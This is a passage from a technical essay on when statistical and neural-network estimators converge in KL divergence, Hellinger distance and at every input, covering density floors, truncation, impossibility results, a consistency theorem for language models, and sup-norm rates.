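But parameters should be merged only if they give the same probabilities. Ma and colleagues correctly merge parameters that differ only in the signs of their squared terms. For log loss, they also merge parameters whose scores differ by a positive factor, because they claim that such rescaling leaves the loss unchanged. This is wrong, because doubling the log-odds from 1 to 2 raises the probability of label 1 from 0.73 to 0.88. Log loss is unchanged only if the scores of all labels shift by the same amount. If rescaled scores counted as equivalent, every positive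 slope $a$ in the two-point logistic regression would be the same point, and the diverging slopes would count as convergent.

Symmetry can still slow the convergence of individual parameters. Mallik shows that the estimate of $\mu$ in the folded normal model usually has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, but of order $n^{-1/4}$ when the true mean is zero. The density depends on $\mu$ only through $\mu^2$, which the data determine with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. When the true mean is zero, $\mu$ and $-\mu$ coincide, and an error of that order in $\mu^2$ corresponds to an error of order $n^{-1/4}$ in $\mu$. The fitted density still converges at the usual rate.

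## When do nearby models have a small KL divergence?

A model can approach the true distribution in total variation or Hellinger distance even though its KL divergence does not go to zero. In an earlier example, the divergence was infinite because the model gave probability zero to a label that could occur. The divergence can also converge to a finite positive value, even if the model always gives positive probability to every label that can occur.

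### A divergence that stays near 1

Let the output be uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the input, so that $p = 1$ there. For $j \ge 2$, let the model $q_j$ have density $e^{-j}$ on an interval of length $1/j$ and a constant density on the rest, which approaches 1 as $j$ grows. The total variation distance between $p$ and $q_j$ is just under $1/j$. On the short interval the log-ratio $\log(p/q_j)$ equals $j$, and the interval has true probability $1/j$, so it contributes exactly 1 to the KL divergence. The rest contributes slightly less than zero:

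$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_j) = \frac1j\cdot j + \Big(1-\frac1j\Big)\log\frac{1-1/j}{1-e^{-j}/j} \;\to\; 1.$$

With density $e^{-cj}$ on the interval the limit would be $c$, and with $e^{-j^2}$ it would be infinite.

The limit of a sequence of models can therefore have a smaller divergence than the models that approach it, but not a larger one. If $q_j$ converges to $q$ in total variation, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \le \liminf_j \mathrm{KL}(p\|q_j)$. This property, called lower semicontinuity, follows from Fatou's lemma because, when $p$ is positive, KL is the average under $p$ of the nonnegative function $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r = q/p$.

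Lower semicontinuity guarantees that any limit of the fitted models is the truth if their KL goes to zero, but it does not guarantee that the approximation error vanishes. Suppose a sieve consists of the models $q_2, \ldots, q_k$, with $k$ growing slowly with the sample size. As $k$ grows, the sieve includes models arbitrarily close to the truth in total variation, but $q_2$ has the smallest KL, about 0.69, so ERM eventually always selects $q_2$. For log loss, the sieve therefore has to come close to the truth in KL.

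### Bounding the likelihood ratio

The trouble in this example comes from the likelihood ratio $p/q$, which is as large as $e^j$. If the ratio never exceeds $V$, closeness in Hellinger distance does imply a small KL. Genovese and Wasserman (2000), in *Rates of Convergence for the Gaussian Mixture Sieve*, use a lemma of Barron and Yang to this effect. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \le 2(2+\log V)\,\mathrm{H}^2(p,q).$$

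To see why the logarithm appears, write squared Hellinger distance as an average under $p$ too, of $\tfrac12(\sqrt r-1)^2$. Near $r = 1$, the KL function $r-1-\log r$ is about four times as large. As $r$ falls to zero, the KL function grows like $\log(1/r)$, while the Hellinger function never exceeds 1/2. So KL can far exceed squared Hellinger distance only where the model underestimates the truth by a huge factor. For the models $q_j$, the bound is nearly exact:

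| $j$ | Total variation | KL | Bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.216 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

If $p$ is at most $B$ and every model's density is at least $b$, the ratio of $p$ to the model's density is at most $B/b$, and KL goes to zero whenever total variation does. In the running example, where $p(1|x) = 0.2+0.6x$, if every model's density is at least 0.01, then $V = 80$ and KL is at most 12.8 times the squared Hellinger distance. If all the log-densities lie between two fixed bounds, KL is continuous in total variation.

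A bounded ratio is not necessary, though. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and $\theta$ have an unbounded ratio, but their KL is $\theta^2/2$, about four times their squared Hellinger distance when $\theta$ is small. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, finds the exact condition. Let $T$ be the part of the average log-ratio that comes from outcomes with a true density more than four times the model's:

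$$T = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\log(p/q)\,\mathbf{1}\{p/q>4\}\big].$$

Then KL is at least $2\mathrm{H}^2$, at least $T/3$ and at most $6\mathrm{H}^2 + T$, so it goes to zero exactly when both $\mathrm{H}$ and $T$ do. For the models $q_j$, $T$ equals 1 for every $j$.

An older condition, due to Wong and Shen, uses a power of the ratio instead of its logarithm. In Kaji's restatement, there must be some $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and some $M$ such that

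$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(p/q)^\delta\,\mathbf{1}\{p/q>e^{1/\delta}\}\big] \le 2M\,\mathrm{H}^2(p,q).$$

KL is then at most $\mathrm{H}^2$ times a factor that grows only like $\log M$. If the left side is bounded but does not go to zero, $M$ can grow like $1/\mathrm{H}^2$, so KL is at most of order $\mathrm{H}^2\log(1/\mathrm{H})$, which still goes to zero. The models $q_j$ do not meet even this weaker condition, because the left side is $e^{\delta j}/j$ for large $j$.

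The KL divergence can exceed the squared Hellinger distance by a logarithmic factor. In one of Kaji's examples, $p$ is the uniform distribution and the model $q$ has density $\theta$ on an interval of length $\theta$ and density $1+\theta$ elsewhere. The average of $p/q$ is at most 2 for every $\theta$, but the KL divergence is about 9 times the squared Hellinger distance at $\theta = 0.01$ and about 17 times at $\theta = 0.0001$. As $\theta$ goes to zero, the KL divergence still converges to zero, but more slowly than the squared Hellinger distance.

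Kaji's convergence theorem for sieve maximum likelihood gives a rate in Hellinger distance and restricts the ratio only for one good approximating model in each class. The fitted model may still give almost no probability to outcomes missing from the sample. Bayesian theorems can use KL in their assumptions but not in their conclusions. *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities* (Norets and Pati, 2014) requires a prior that puts enough weight on models with small KL, but proves convergence only in Hellinger distance and total variation, averaged over inputs.

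### What a density floor costs

A density floor bounds the ratio for every model in the class, including the fitted one. But a fixed floor prevents convergence when the true probability of a label is zero for some inputs. Suppose label 1 never occurs for $x < 1/2$ and has probability 1/2 for $x > 1/2$. A two-cell histogram could represent this exactly, but with a floor of 0.01 it must give label 1 a probability of at least 0.01 in the left cell. The KL there is at least $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$, so the average KL never falls below 0.005. With a floor of $b_n$, the smallest possible average KL is about $b_n/2$, which vanishes only if the floor falls to zero.

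The approximation lemma for positive densities does not cover truths with zeros, but mixing in a little of the uniform distribution solves this. Let $K$ be the number of labels or the volume of the output set, and let

$$p_a(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)+a/K}{1+a}.$$

Since $p_a \ge p/(1+a)$, the KL from $p$ to $p_a$ is at most $\log(1+a) \le a$ at every input. If $p$ is continuous, $\log p_a$ is continuous and finite, so any score within $e$ of it gives a model whose KL from $p$ is at most $a + 2e$ at every input. The approximation error of a sieve that can approximate every continuous score therefore goes to zero, even if $p$ is zero in places. If the uniform law also holds and the fitted model nearly minimises the empirical risk, its average KL goes to zero.

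The growth condition becomes stricter as the floor $b_n$ falls, but it can still hold when the floor falls very quickly. A histogram with $n^{1/3}$ cells satisfies it even with $b_n = e^{-n^{1/4}}$, because the squared range of the loss is then only $\sqrt n$.

Another option is to smooth the model after fitting it. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*, replace $q$ by $\tilde q = (q+a/K)/(1+a)$. This increases the squared Hellinger distance from the truth by at most $a$. If $p \le B$, it also keeps the likelihood ratio below $2BK/a$. For $a = 1/n$, the lemma of Barron and Yang gives

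$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|\tilde q) \le 2\big(2+\log(2nBK)\big)\Big(\mathrm{H}^2(p,q)+\frac1n\Big).$$

Smoothing thus turns a rate in squared Hellinger distance into a rate in KL that is slower by a factor of order $\log n$. In the first example, smoothing $q_{100}$ with $a = 0.01$ lowers its KL from 0.99 to 0.036.

On an unbounded output set, no density can have a constant floor, because it would integrate to infinity. Genovese and Wasserman instead add a long-tailed component to a sieve of Gaussian mixtures. When the truth is a mixture of Gaussians whose means and variances lie in a compact set, this improves their bound on the Hellinger distance from about $n^{-1/6}$ to about $n^{-1/4}$. Without compactness, they obtain a rate only with the added component. (Ghosal and van der Vaart later came close to $n^{-1/2}$ for components with a known lower bound on their variance.)

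### Infinite risk and truncation

Without a floor on the predicted probabilities, the expected KL can be infinite at every sample size even though the KL converges to zero with probability one. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and the model predicts 1 with probability equal to the observed fraction of 1s. With probability $2^{1-n}$ all $n$ labels agree and the KL is infinite, so its expectation is infinite for every $n$. But with probability one both labels eventually appear, and the KL goes to zero as the observed fraction converges to $1/2$.

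The same difficulty arises for neural classifiers. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, deal with it by truncating the divergence. Truncation caps the log-ratio at a constant $C$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_C(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y|x)\min\Big\{C,\ \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\Big\}.$$

The truncated divergence is at most $C$ and at most $2(2+C)\mathrm{H}^2$, so it goes to zero whenever the Hellinger distance does, even if the KL divergence does not. With $C = 5$, the truncated divergence of $q_{100}$ is 0.04, while its KL divergence is 0.99. Unlike a density floor, truncation does not change the model, so the model's log loss on new data can still be infinite.

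### The best rates without a lower bound

Bilodeau and colleagues determine, up to logarithmic factors, the best average KL that any estimator can guarantee over a class of conditional densities. They assume that the class contains the true density and that its densities have an upper bound, but they need no lower bound. The rate is $\epsilon_n^2$, where $\epsilon_n$ again solves an equation of the form $H(\epsilon_n) = n\epsilon_n^2$. The Hellinger entropy $H$ measures how many clearly different models there are on $n$ inputs, for the least favourable choice of inputs.

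Because the entropy involves only $n$ inputs at a time, the input space may be unbounded, and nobody has to estimate the input distribution. One example is the class of models on the real line that give label 1 one probability below a threshold and another above it. No finite set of models covers this class at every input at once, because two models with different thresholds give different probabilities at inputs between those thresholds. The achievable average KL is nevertheless of order $(\log n)^2/n$.

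Probabilities near zero make estimation harder. Suppose there are two labels and one input between 0 and 1, and $p(1|x)$ has bounded slope. The best rate is about $n^{-2/3}$ if $p(1|x)$ stays away from 0 and 1, but only about $n^{-1/2}$ if it may reach them. A rough calculation explains the difference. Consider a bump in $p(1|x)$ of height and width $w$. Where the probability is moderate, missing the bump adds a KL of order $w^2$ at inputs inside it, and detecting it from $n$ data points requires $n \cdot w \cdot w^2$ to be at least of order 1. The smallest detectable bump thus has $w \approx n^{-1/3}$, and the error is about $n^{-2/3}$. Where the probability is zero outside the bump, missing it adds a KL of order $w$ at those inputs. The smallest detectable bump then has $w \approx n^{-1/2}$, and the error is also about $n^{-1/2}$. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much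 data in the first case and 100 times as much in the second.

An estimator other than ERM achieves the general rates. It uses half of the sample to choose a finite set of representative models, smooths each one, and averages them with weights that depend on their likelihood on the other half. Smoothed maximum likelihood matches these rates up to logarithmic factors if a related entropy, based on upper and lower brackets, grows no faster than $\epsilon^{-2}$. For richer classes, its rate can be slower.

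Bilodeau and colleagues construct a convex class of functions that give the probability of label 1. The functions are Hölder continuous with exponent $\gamma < 1/2$ and take values between 7/16 and 9/16. When the true probability is 1/2 everywhere, the squared Hellinger distance of the maximum likelihood fit is, with high probability, at least of order $(n\log n)^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 1/4$ this lower bound is about $n^{-1/4}$, while their estimator achieves about $n^{-1/3}$. A density floor cannot help because all the probabilities are already far from zero.

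### Why no estimator works for every distribution

These rates depend on restrictions on the true distribution. Barron, Györfi and van der Meulen showed in 1992 that consistency in KL is impossible without such restrictions. Györfi and van der Meulen (1994), in *Density estimation consistent in information divergence*, prove that for any sequence of density estimates there is a density with finite entropy and arbitrarily many derivatives whose KL divergence to every estimate is infinite. Devroye and Györfi (2002) add that consistent estimation in KL is impossible even for discrete distributions with known support.

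For discrete distributions, the proof can be short. Let the outputs be the positive integers, and take any rule that turns a sample into an estimate $q$. Set $k_0 = 1$ and choose $k_1 < k_2 < \cdots$ one at a time. Given $k_{i-1}$, only finitely many samples have at most $i$ values, none larger than $k_{i-1}$. The estimate from each such sample gives probabilities that tend to zero as the integers grow. So some $k_i > k_{i-1}$ has probability at most $e^{-2^i}$ under all of these estimates.

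Now let the truth be an equal mixture of a geometric distribution, which gives every integer positive probability, and a distribution that gives each $k_i$ probability $2^{-i}$. Any actual sample is among the samples considered at step $i$ once $i$ is large enough. From then on, each $k_i$ contributes at least $2^{-i-1} \cdot 2^i = 1/2$ to the expected log loss, which is therefore infinite. The truth has finite entropy, so the KL is infinite for every sample of every size. (The observed frequencies still converge to this truth in total variation.)

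The argument depends on choosing the true distribution after the estimator, so it does not rule out an estimator that is consistent for a restricted set of true distributions. It also requires infinitely many possible outputs. With finitely many, smoothed frequencies are consistent for every distribution. On a bounded interval, mixing any estimate with the uniform density keeps the KL divergence finite for every true density with finite entropy.

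### A consistency theorem for language models

If a document can be a string of any finite length, there are infinitely many possible documents. A consistency theorem for language models therefore has to restrict the true distribution. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, a paper about whether word predictability explains reading difficulty, Cotterell (2026) proves such a theorem under a restriction on average document length.

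A language model gives a probability $q(u)$ to every finite string $u$ of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This probability is a product of next-token probabilities, one for each of the $|u|$ tokens and one for the marker that ends the string. The data are independent strings from a true distribution $p$, and the estimator maximises the likelihood over a fixed class. The theorem has three conditions:

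- The class is compact under pointwise convergence, which means convergence of the probability of each string.
- A single function of $u$ with finite expectation under $p$ is at least as large as $|\log q(u)|$ for every model in the class.
- The expected length of a string under $p$ is finite.

The KL divergence of the fitted model then converges with probability one to the smallest KL divergence in the class. This limit is zero if the class contains the true distribution.

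A floor $\eta$ on every next-token probability, including that of the end marker, reduces the second condition to the third. The probability $q(u)$ is a product of $|u|+1$ factors that are each at least $\eta$, so

$$|\log q(u)| \le (|u|+1)\log(1/\eta).$$

The right side has finite expectation exactly when the expected length is finite. For example, the loss is at most 20.7 per token when $\eta = 10^{-9}$.

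The floor also prevents a failure of compactness. Consider a model with a one-token vocabulary that ends the string with probability $1/m$ at each step. As $m$ grows, the expected length goes to infinity and the probability of every finite string goes to zero, so the pointwise limit is not a probability distribution. With a floor, a model produces a string of at least $t$ tokens with probability at most $(1-\eta)^t$. Its expected length is then at most $(1-\eta)/\eta$, and no probability is lost to ever longer strings in the limit. This step requires no assumption about the expected length of the true strings. The class must also contain its own limits. The class of all language models with floor $\eta$ does, and so does a network family whose predictions depend continuously on its weights, if the weights lie in a compact set.

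Under these conditions, KL is continuous even though the log-probabilities are unbounded. If the probability of each string converges, so does its logarithm, and the dominating function lets the expectations converge too. Cotterell then uses compactness and domination to prove a uniform law of large numbers, and the rest of the proof follows White's earlier work.

The result itself needs the restriction on length. A model with floor $\eta$ gives a string $u$ probability at most $(1-\eta)^{|u|}$, so its log loss on $u$ is at least $|u|\log\frac{1}{1-\eta}$. If the true expected length were infinite and the entropy finite, every model with a floor would have infinite KL divergence.

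The KL divergence between two distributions over strings is the sum over contexts of the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, weighted by the probability that a string begins with that context. The weights sum to the expected length plus one, so a small KL divergence over strings implies a small average KL divergence for next-token predictions.

A fixed floor again increases the KL if some tokens are impossible in some contexts. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, only 1,000 of them can occur in each context, and the floor is $10^{-9}$. The model then assigns a total probability of at least 0.000049 to impossible tokens at each step. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, this adds about 0.05 to the KL.

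### Letting the language-model class grow

Although Cotterell's class is fixed, the uniform law also holds for growing classes as long as the floor stays fixed, because they all lie within the compact class of all language models with that floor. A direct calculation confirms this. Let $\hat p(u)$ be the fraction of the $n$ sampled strings that equal $u$. For every model with floor $\eta$,

$$|R_n(q)-R(q)| \le \log(1/\eta)\,W_n, \qquad W_n = \sum_u (|u|+1)\,|\hat p(u)-p(u)|.$$

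With probability one, the observed frequencies and the average length converge to their true values, so $W_n$ goes to zero. The classes may therefore grow at any speed. Even ERM over all language models with the floor, which nearly memorises the sample, has a KL divergence that converges to the smallest value possible under the floor.

This works because each string with positive probability eventually recurs, which is also why label frequencies converge when there are only ten possible inputs. But in practice, documents of 1,000 tokens hardly ever recur, so the observed frequencies have almost no overlap with the true distribution. $W_n$ therefore stays near 2,000 at any realistic sample size, which makes the bound useless.

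To remove the cost of the floor, it has to fall with the sample size. Then no single function dominates the losses of all the classes, and the bound on the models' expected length goes to infinity. Both conditions of the fixed-class theorem fail for the sequence as a whole, but the risk decomposition still applies. Let $\hat q_n$ minimise the sample risk over all language models with floor $\eta_n$, and let $V$ now be the number of possible next tokens, including the end marker. Mixing each true next-token distribution with a little of the uniform distribution gives a comparison model that respects the floor, so

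$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat q_n) \le 2\log(1/\eta_n)\,W_n + (\mathbb{E}|u|+1)\log\frac{1}{1-V\eta_n}.$$

The right side goes to zero if the floor falls slowly enough. How slowly it must fall depends on $W_n$, and therefore on the unknown distribution. No probability mass can escape to infinity in the limit, because the total variation distance goes to zero whenever the KL divergence does.

Networks of limited size can satisfy a uniform law without waiting for whole documents to recur. If no document has more than $t$ tokens, the loss has a range of at most $(t+1)\log(1/\eta_n)$. The covering argument then requires

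$$(t+1)^2\log^2(1/\eta_n)\,\log N_n(\varepsilon) = o(n) \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon>0,$$

where $n$ counts documents and $N_n(\varepsilon)$ is the covering number for the log-probabilities of whole documents. The KL of the fitted networks goes to zero if their approximation error, measured in KL, also vanishes.

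## When does average convergence hold at every input?

Suppose a model equals the truth except on a set of inputs with total probability 0.001. There it gives label 1 probability 0.9, while the true probability is 0.5. The KL divergence at those inputs is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51.$$

The uniform KL is therefore about 0.51, but the average KL is only about 0.0005. Shrinking the set reduces only the average.

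Such a spike is hard to detect with test data. About ten of 10,000 fresh data points fall in the set. The spike raises the expected log loss by 0.0005, while the average difference between the model's loss and the truth's over those 10,000 points has a standard deviation of about 0.0004.

The approximation theorem of Ma and colleagues does not exclude spikes either. It guarantees that some model in the class has a small KL at every input, but another model with a narrow spike can have almost the same average loss. The subsequence proof excludes spikes by assuming relative compactness, but it gives no rate. Limiting the slope of the models gives an explicit bound.

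### How a slope limit excludes spikes

Let the input be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $f(x)$ be the model's probability of label 1 minus the true one. Suppose that the slope of $f$ is at most $L$. (If the model's slope is at most $a$ and the truth's at most $b$, then $L = a+b$ works.) Let $M$ be the largest value of $|f|$, reached at $x^*$. The error can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance from $x^*$, so

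$$|f(x)| \ge M - L|x-x^*|.$$

The error is thus at least as large as a tent of height $M$. The tent adds least to the mean squared error when $x^*$ is an endpoint of the interval, because only half of the tent then lies inside. If $M \le L$, this half fits into the interval completely, and

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2] \ge \int_0^{M/L}(M-Lt)^2\,dt = \frac{M^3}{3L}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M^3 \le 3L\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2].$$

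The condition $M \le L$ holds whenever the mean squared error is below $L^2/3$.

For two labels, Pinsker's inequality bounds the mean squared error by half the average KL. In the earlier sieve of tanh networks, the log-odds have a slope of at most 10, so the probabilities have a slope of at most 2.5. The true probability in the running example has slope 0.6, so $L = 2.5 + 0.6 = 3.1$. If the average KL is 0.001, the largest error is at most 0.17 and the uniform KL is at most 0.21. Reducing the average KL a thousandfold, to one millionth, reduces the bound on the largest error only tenfold, to 0.017, and the bound on the uniform KL to 0.0009.

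With $d$ inputs, let the input be uniform on the unit cube, and suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one coordinate. The worst place for $x^*$ is now a corner, and the same calculation gives

$$M^{d+2} \le \frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{2}\,L^d\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2] \qquad\text{if } M \le L.$$

For $L = 1$, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows:

| Inputs $d$ | Largest possible error when the mean squared error is $10^{-6}$ | Mean squared error needed to guarantee a largest error of 0.1 |
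|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | $3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 10 | 0.45 | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| 100 | 0.95 | $2\times10^{-106}$ |

A spike at a corner attains the bound, so the slope limit alone cannot give a better one. In 100 dimensions, a spike of height 0.9 with $L=1$ occupies $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of the cube's volume.

Bounding higher derivatives gives a better exponent. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gagliardo-Nirenberg inequality. By this inequality, if the error function has $s$ bounded derivatives, its largest value is at most a constant times the root mean square error raised to the exponent $2s/(2s+d)$. The case $s=1$ is the bound above, up to the constant. With 100 inputs ($d=100$), the exponent is about 0.02 for one bounded derivative and 2/3 for a hundred.

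### Why a smooth truth is not enough

These bounds require the fitted models to be smooth, which a smooth truth does not guarantee. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips at every input, so the truth is the constant 1/2. The class contains this constant and every continuous model that equals 1/2 except for one plateau at height 0.9, which may have any location, any width and arbitrarily steep sides.

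If the sample contains at least one 1, ERM does not choose the truth, because a sufficiently narrow plateau around that point lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.11 and leaves all other losses unchanged. In a large sample, ERM places the plateau on a stretch of inputs that happens to be rich in 1s. Each 1 on the plateau lowers the total loss by 0.59, and each 0 raises it by 1.61. The best stretch contains a number of points of order $\log n$, roughly two dozen when $n = 10{,}000$. The average KL at that sample size is about 0.001, and it goes to zero as the sample grows, but the uniform KL is 0.51 at every sample size.

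In this example, the class contains the truth, the uniform law holds, and ERM finds the exact minimum. Only relative compactness fails, because the class does not limit how narrow a plateau can be.

### Rare inputs, absent inputs and a change of input distribution

The uniform KL is the largest average KL over all input distributions. If it is small, the average KL therefore stays small under any later change in the input distribution that leaves $p(y|x)$ the same (covariate shift). A small average KL in training guarantees this only for moderate changes. If no region becomes more than $C$ times as probable as in training, the average KL grows by a factor of at most $C$. If the spike region's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the average KL rises from 0.0005 to 0.26.

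Outside the support of the training inputs, the data restrict the predictions only through the model class. Logistic regression, for example, extends its fitted line, whether or not the line is accurate there. If the slope of $f$ is limited, the error at distance $r$ beyond the support exceeds the error at the edge by at most $Lr$.

Where inputs are rare but possible, convergence is slow. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, quantify this for regression with one input, squared error and normal noise. They minimise over all functions with slope at most 1, and the truth must be slightly less steep than that. With high probability, the error at every input $x$ is at most a constant times $t(x)$, the solution of

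$$t(x)^2\, P\big(|X-x|\le t(x)\big) = \frac{\log n}{n}.$$

To see where this equation comes from, consider a tent of height $t$ and slope 1 around $x$. It affects about $nP(|X-x|\le t)$ data points, and noise can hide it if $t^2$ times this number is below about $\log n$. For a smooth input density $\rho$ that is not too close to zero, $t(x)$ is of order

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n\rho(x)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

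The error is about ten times as large where inputs are a thousand times rarer. No estimator can improve on $t(x)$ by more than a constant factor. The result requires the input distribution to be doubling, meaning that doubling the length of a short interval multiplies its probability by at most a fixed factor. This condition excludes distributions with gaps.

The proof is by contradiction. If the fit were too far from the truth near some input, a small change to it there would lower the sum of squares without breaking the slope limit, so the fit could not have been a minimiser. Least squares therefore smooths more where data are scarce, even though it minimises a single sum over all the data. Kernel smoothing with a single bandwidth cannot adapt in this way.

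Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov also calculate how covariate shift affects the error. Suppose the training density is proportional to $x^a$, so that inputs near zero are rare, and the new inputs are uniform. Ignoring logarithms, the mean squared error on the new inputs is still of order $n^{-2/3}$ if $a$ is below 3/2, and of order $n^{-3/(3+a)}$ if $a$ is larger. For $a = 3$, this is $n^{-1/2}$, and additional data from the new distribution help once there are somewhat more than $\sqrt n$ observations. The method for combining the two samples fits each separately and, at each input, uses the fit with the smaller estimated $t(x)$.

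These results also apply to some very large networks. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov study ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of their input and zero, with one hidden layer of at least $n-1$ units and a slope limit. They show that any least-squares minimiser over these networks also minimises the squared error over all functions with the same slope limit. A network with one input variable can therefore converge at every input even when it has more parameters than data points.

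In some particle physics problems, the training data deliberately omit part of the input space. To detect pairs of Higgs bosons that decay into four bottom quarks, physicists need the distribution of background events that look similar. They train a classifier with log loss in a region where no signal can occur, then extend the classifier to the region where signal can occur. Ding and colleagues bound the error of this method, but their bound contains a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ that more data do not reduce. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between the true risk in the training region and the true risk everywhere. This difference is small only if no network in the class can do well in the training region and badly outside it.

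### Rates for the largest error

In principle, estimating a function well everywhere is only slightly harder than estimating it well on average. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that, for regression functions with $s$ bounded derivatives and $d$ inputs, the best possible maximum error over all inputs is of order $(n/\log n)^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which is larger than the best possible root mean square error by only a logarithmic factor.

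Chen and Christensen (2014), in *Optimal Uniform Convergence Rates and Asymptotic Normality for Series Estimators*, prove that series least squares attains Stone's rate. This method fits a weighted sum of $K$ fixed functions, such as splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) or wavelets. Their proof splits the error into two parts:

- Without noise, least squares projects the truth onto the sums of the $K$ functions. For splines and wavelets, this projection increases the largest value of any function by at most a fixed factor. The largest error is therefore within a constant factor of the smallest one that any such sum can achieve.
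- The noise adds an error of order $\sqrt{K(\log n)/n}$. Each of the $K$ functions covers a small region with about $n/K$ data points, and the logarithm comes from taking the worst region.

If the inputs lie in a cube, it is enough for the input density to be bounded above and below by positive constants. The data may be dependent over time if the dependence fades quickly enough, and the noise may have heavy tails if it has a finite moment of order $2+d/s$.

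Cattaneo, Feng and Shigida (2024), in *Uniform Estimation and Inference for Nonparametric Partitioning-Based M-Estimators*, extend the rate to many other losses, including log loss with two labels. The largest error of the fitted log-odds is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log n}{n}} + K^{-s/d},$$

and the best choice of $K$ gives Stone's rate. The true log-odds must be bounded with $s$ bounded derivatives, and the input density must be continuous with a positive lower bound.

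Their theorem covers histograms, which are not continuous, so it does not rely on relative compactness in the space of continuous functions. It also does not require the slope limit that many sieve studies impose. Spikes are impossible because no feature of the model can be narrower than a cell, and every cell contains many data points. In the coin-flip example, by contrast, ERM could choose a feature's width. For the earlier sine-curve histogram with 30 bins and 10,000 data points, the root mean square error of the probabilities is about 0.03 and the largest error is typically about 0.09.

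Cattaneo and colleagues require little more than $K/n \to 0$ for histograms and for separate polynomials in each cell. For connected pieces, such as splines, their general result requires $K^2/n \to 0$, up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether this stricter condition is necessary.

### Neural networks

Training a neural network changes its hidden units, so the network is not a weighted sum of fixed functions. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) gives this as the reason that the analysis of series estimators does not apply to neural networks, and proposes adversarial training. This method, usually used to make predictions robust to small changes in the input, replaces the loss at each sampled input with the largest loss at any input within a distance $h$ of it.

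The method can be inconsistent in its ordinary form. If the truth is $f(x)=x$, the noise is standard normal and $h = 0.05$, the best straight line under the adversarial loss has a slope of about 0.5, even with unlimited data. This is because the loss compares the noisy output at one input with the prediction at another, and a flatter line reduces the worst mismatch.

Imaizumi corrects this by comparing the prediction at the shifted input with a preliminary estimate of the truth at that same input. If the fitted network has an error of size $M$ at $x^*$, this error now affects every sampled input within $h$ of $x^*$. When the input density has a positive lower bound, such inputs have probability of order at least $h^d$, so the average adversarial error is at least of order $h^dM^2$. Since $h$ can stay fixed as the sample grows, the largest error converges at Stone's rate, up to logarithms.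 (The product of width and depth should grow like $n^{d/(4s+2d)}$, not like $n^{2s/(2s+d)}$ as the corollary states.)

However, the preliminary estimate must already converge at this rate at every input, so another method, such as nearest neighbours or splines, has to achieve that convergence first. The factor $h^{-d}$ in the bound is also enormous when the input has many dimensions. With $h=0.1$ and $d=100$, it is $10^{100}$. Imaizumi extends the theory to other losses, but only those symmetric in prediction and output, which excludes log loss.

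Without such a correction, the largest error of a least-squares fit can be much larger than its average error. Ding and colleagues prove this for sufficiently large ReLU networks with $d \geq 2$ inputs, even if the truth is smooth and all fitted networks share one slope limit. For the least favourable truth, the expected largest error is at least of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. With ten inputs and five derivatives, the root mean square error can be of order $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, while the largest error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/11}$. Reducing the root mean square error tenfold then takes about ten thousand times as much data, and reducing the largest error tenfold takes at least a hundred billion times as much.

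A rough calculation suggests why the rate is slow. A cone-shaped spike of height $M$ and slope 1 covers about $nM^d$ data points. In the best location, it can lower the sum of squares by about $M\sqrt{nM^d\log n}$ by fitting the noise, while its own error adds about $nM^{d+2}$. The reduction exceeds the addition for heights up to order $(\log n/n)^{1/(d+2)}$, however smooth the truth is. Ding and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the architecture and not to overfitting, but on this calculation the network does fit noise, with spikes too small for the slope limit to exclude.

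Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, consider the case where the true function may be any ReLU network of a given size. They prove that the number of samples any algorithm needs to guarantee a given maximum error over all inputs grows exponentially with both the network's depth and its input dimension.

For networks with smooth units, such as the SiLU $x/(1+e^{-x})$, Ding and colleagues obtain a much faster rate. One of their theorems, for log loss with two labels, assumes that the input density has positive lower and upper bounds and that the log-odds are bounded. If the true log-odds are also built from functions of at most two variables with two bounded derivatives each, the largest error in the log-odds shrinks almost like $n^{-1/4}$, whatever the number of input variables. The uniform KL is at most one eighth of the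 square of this error.

It also assumes that, for every $m$, the $m$-th derivatives of the networks are at most $(Am)^m$ for some constant $A$. This assumption excludes spikes. Smooth units alone would not, because a SiLU network with large weights can be arbitrarily steep. Ding and colleagues support the assumption by constructing approximating networks with similar bounds, but only outside a set of arbitrarily small volume, and a spike can fit inside such a set.

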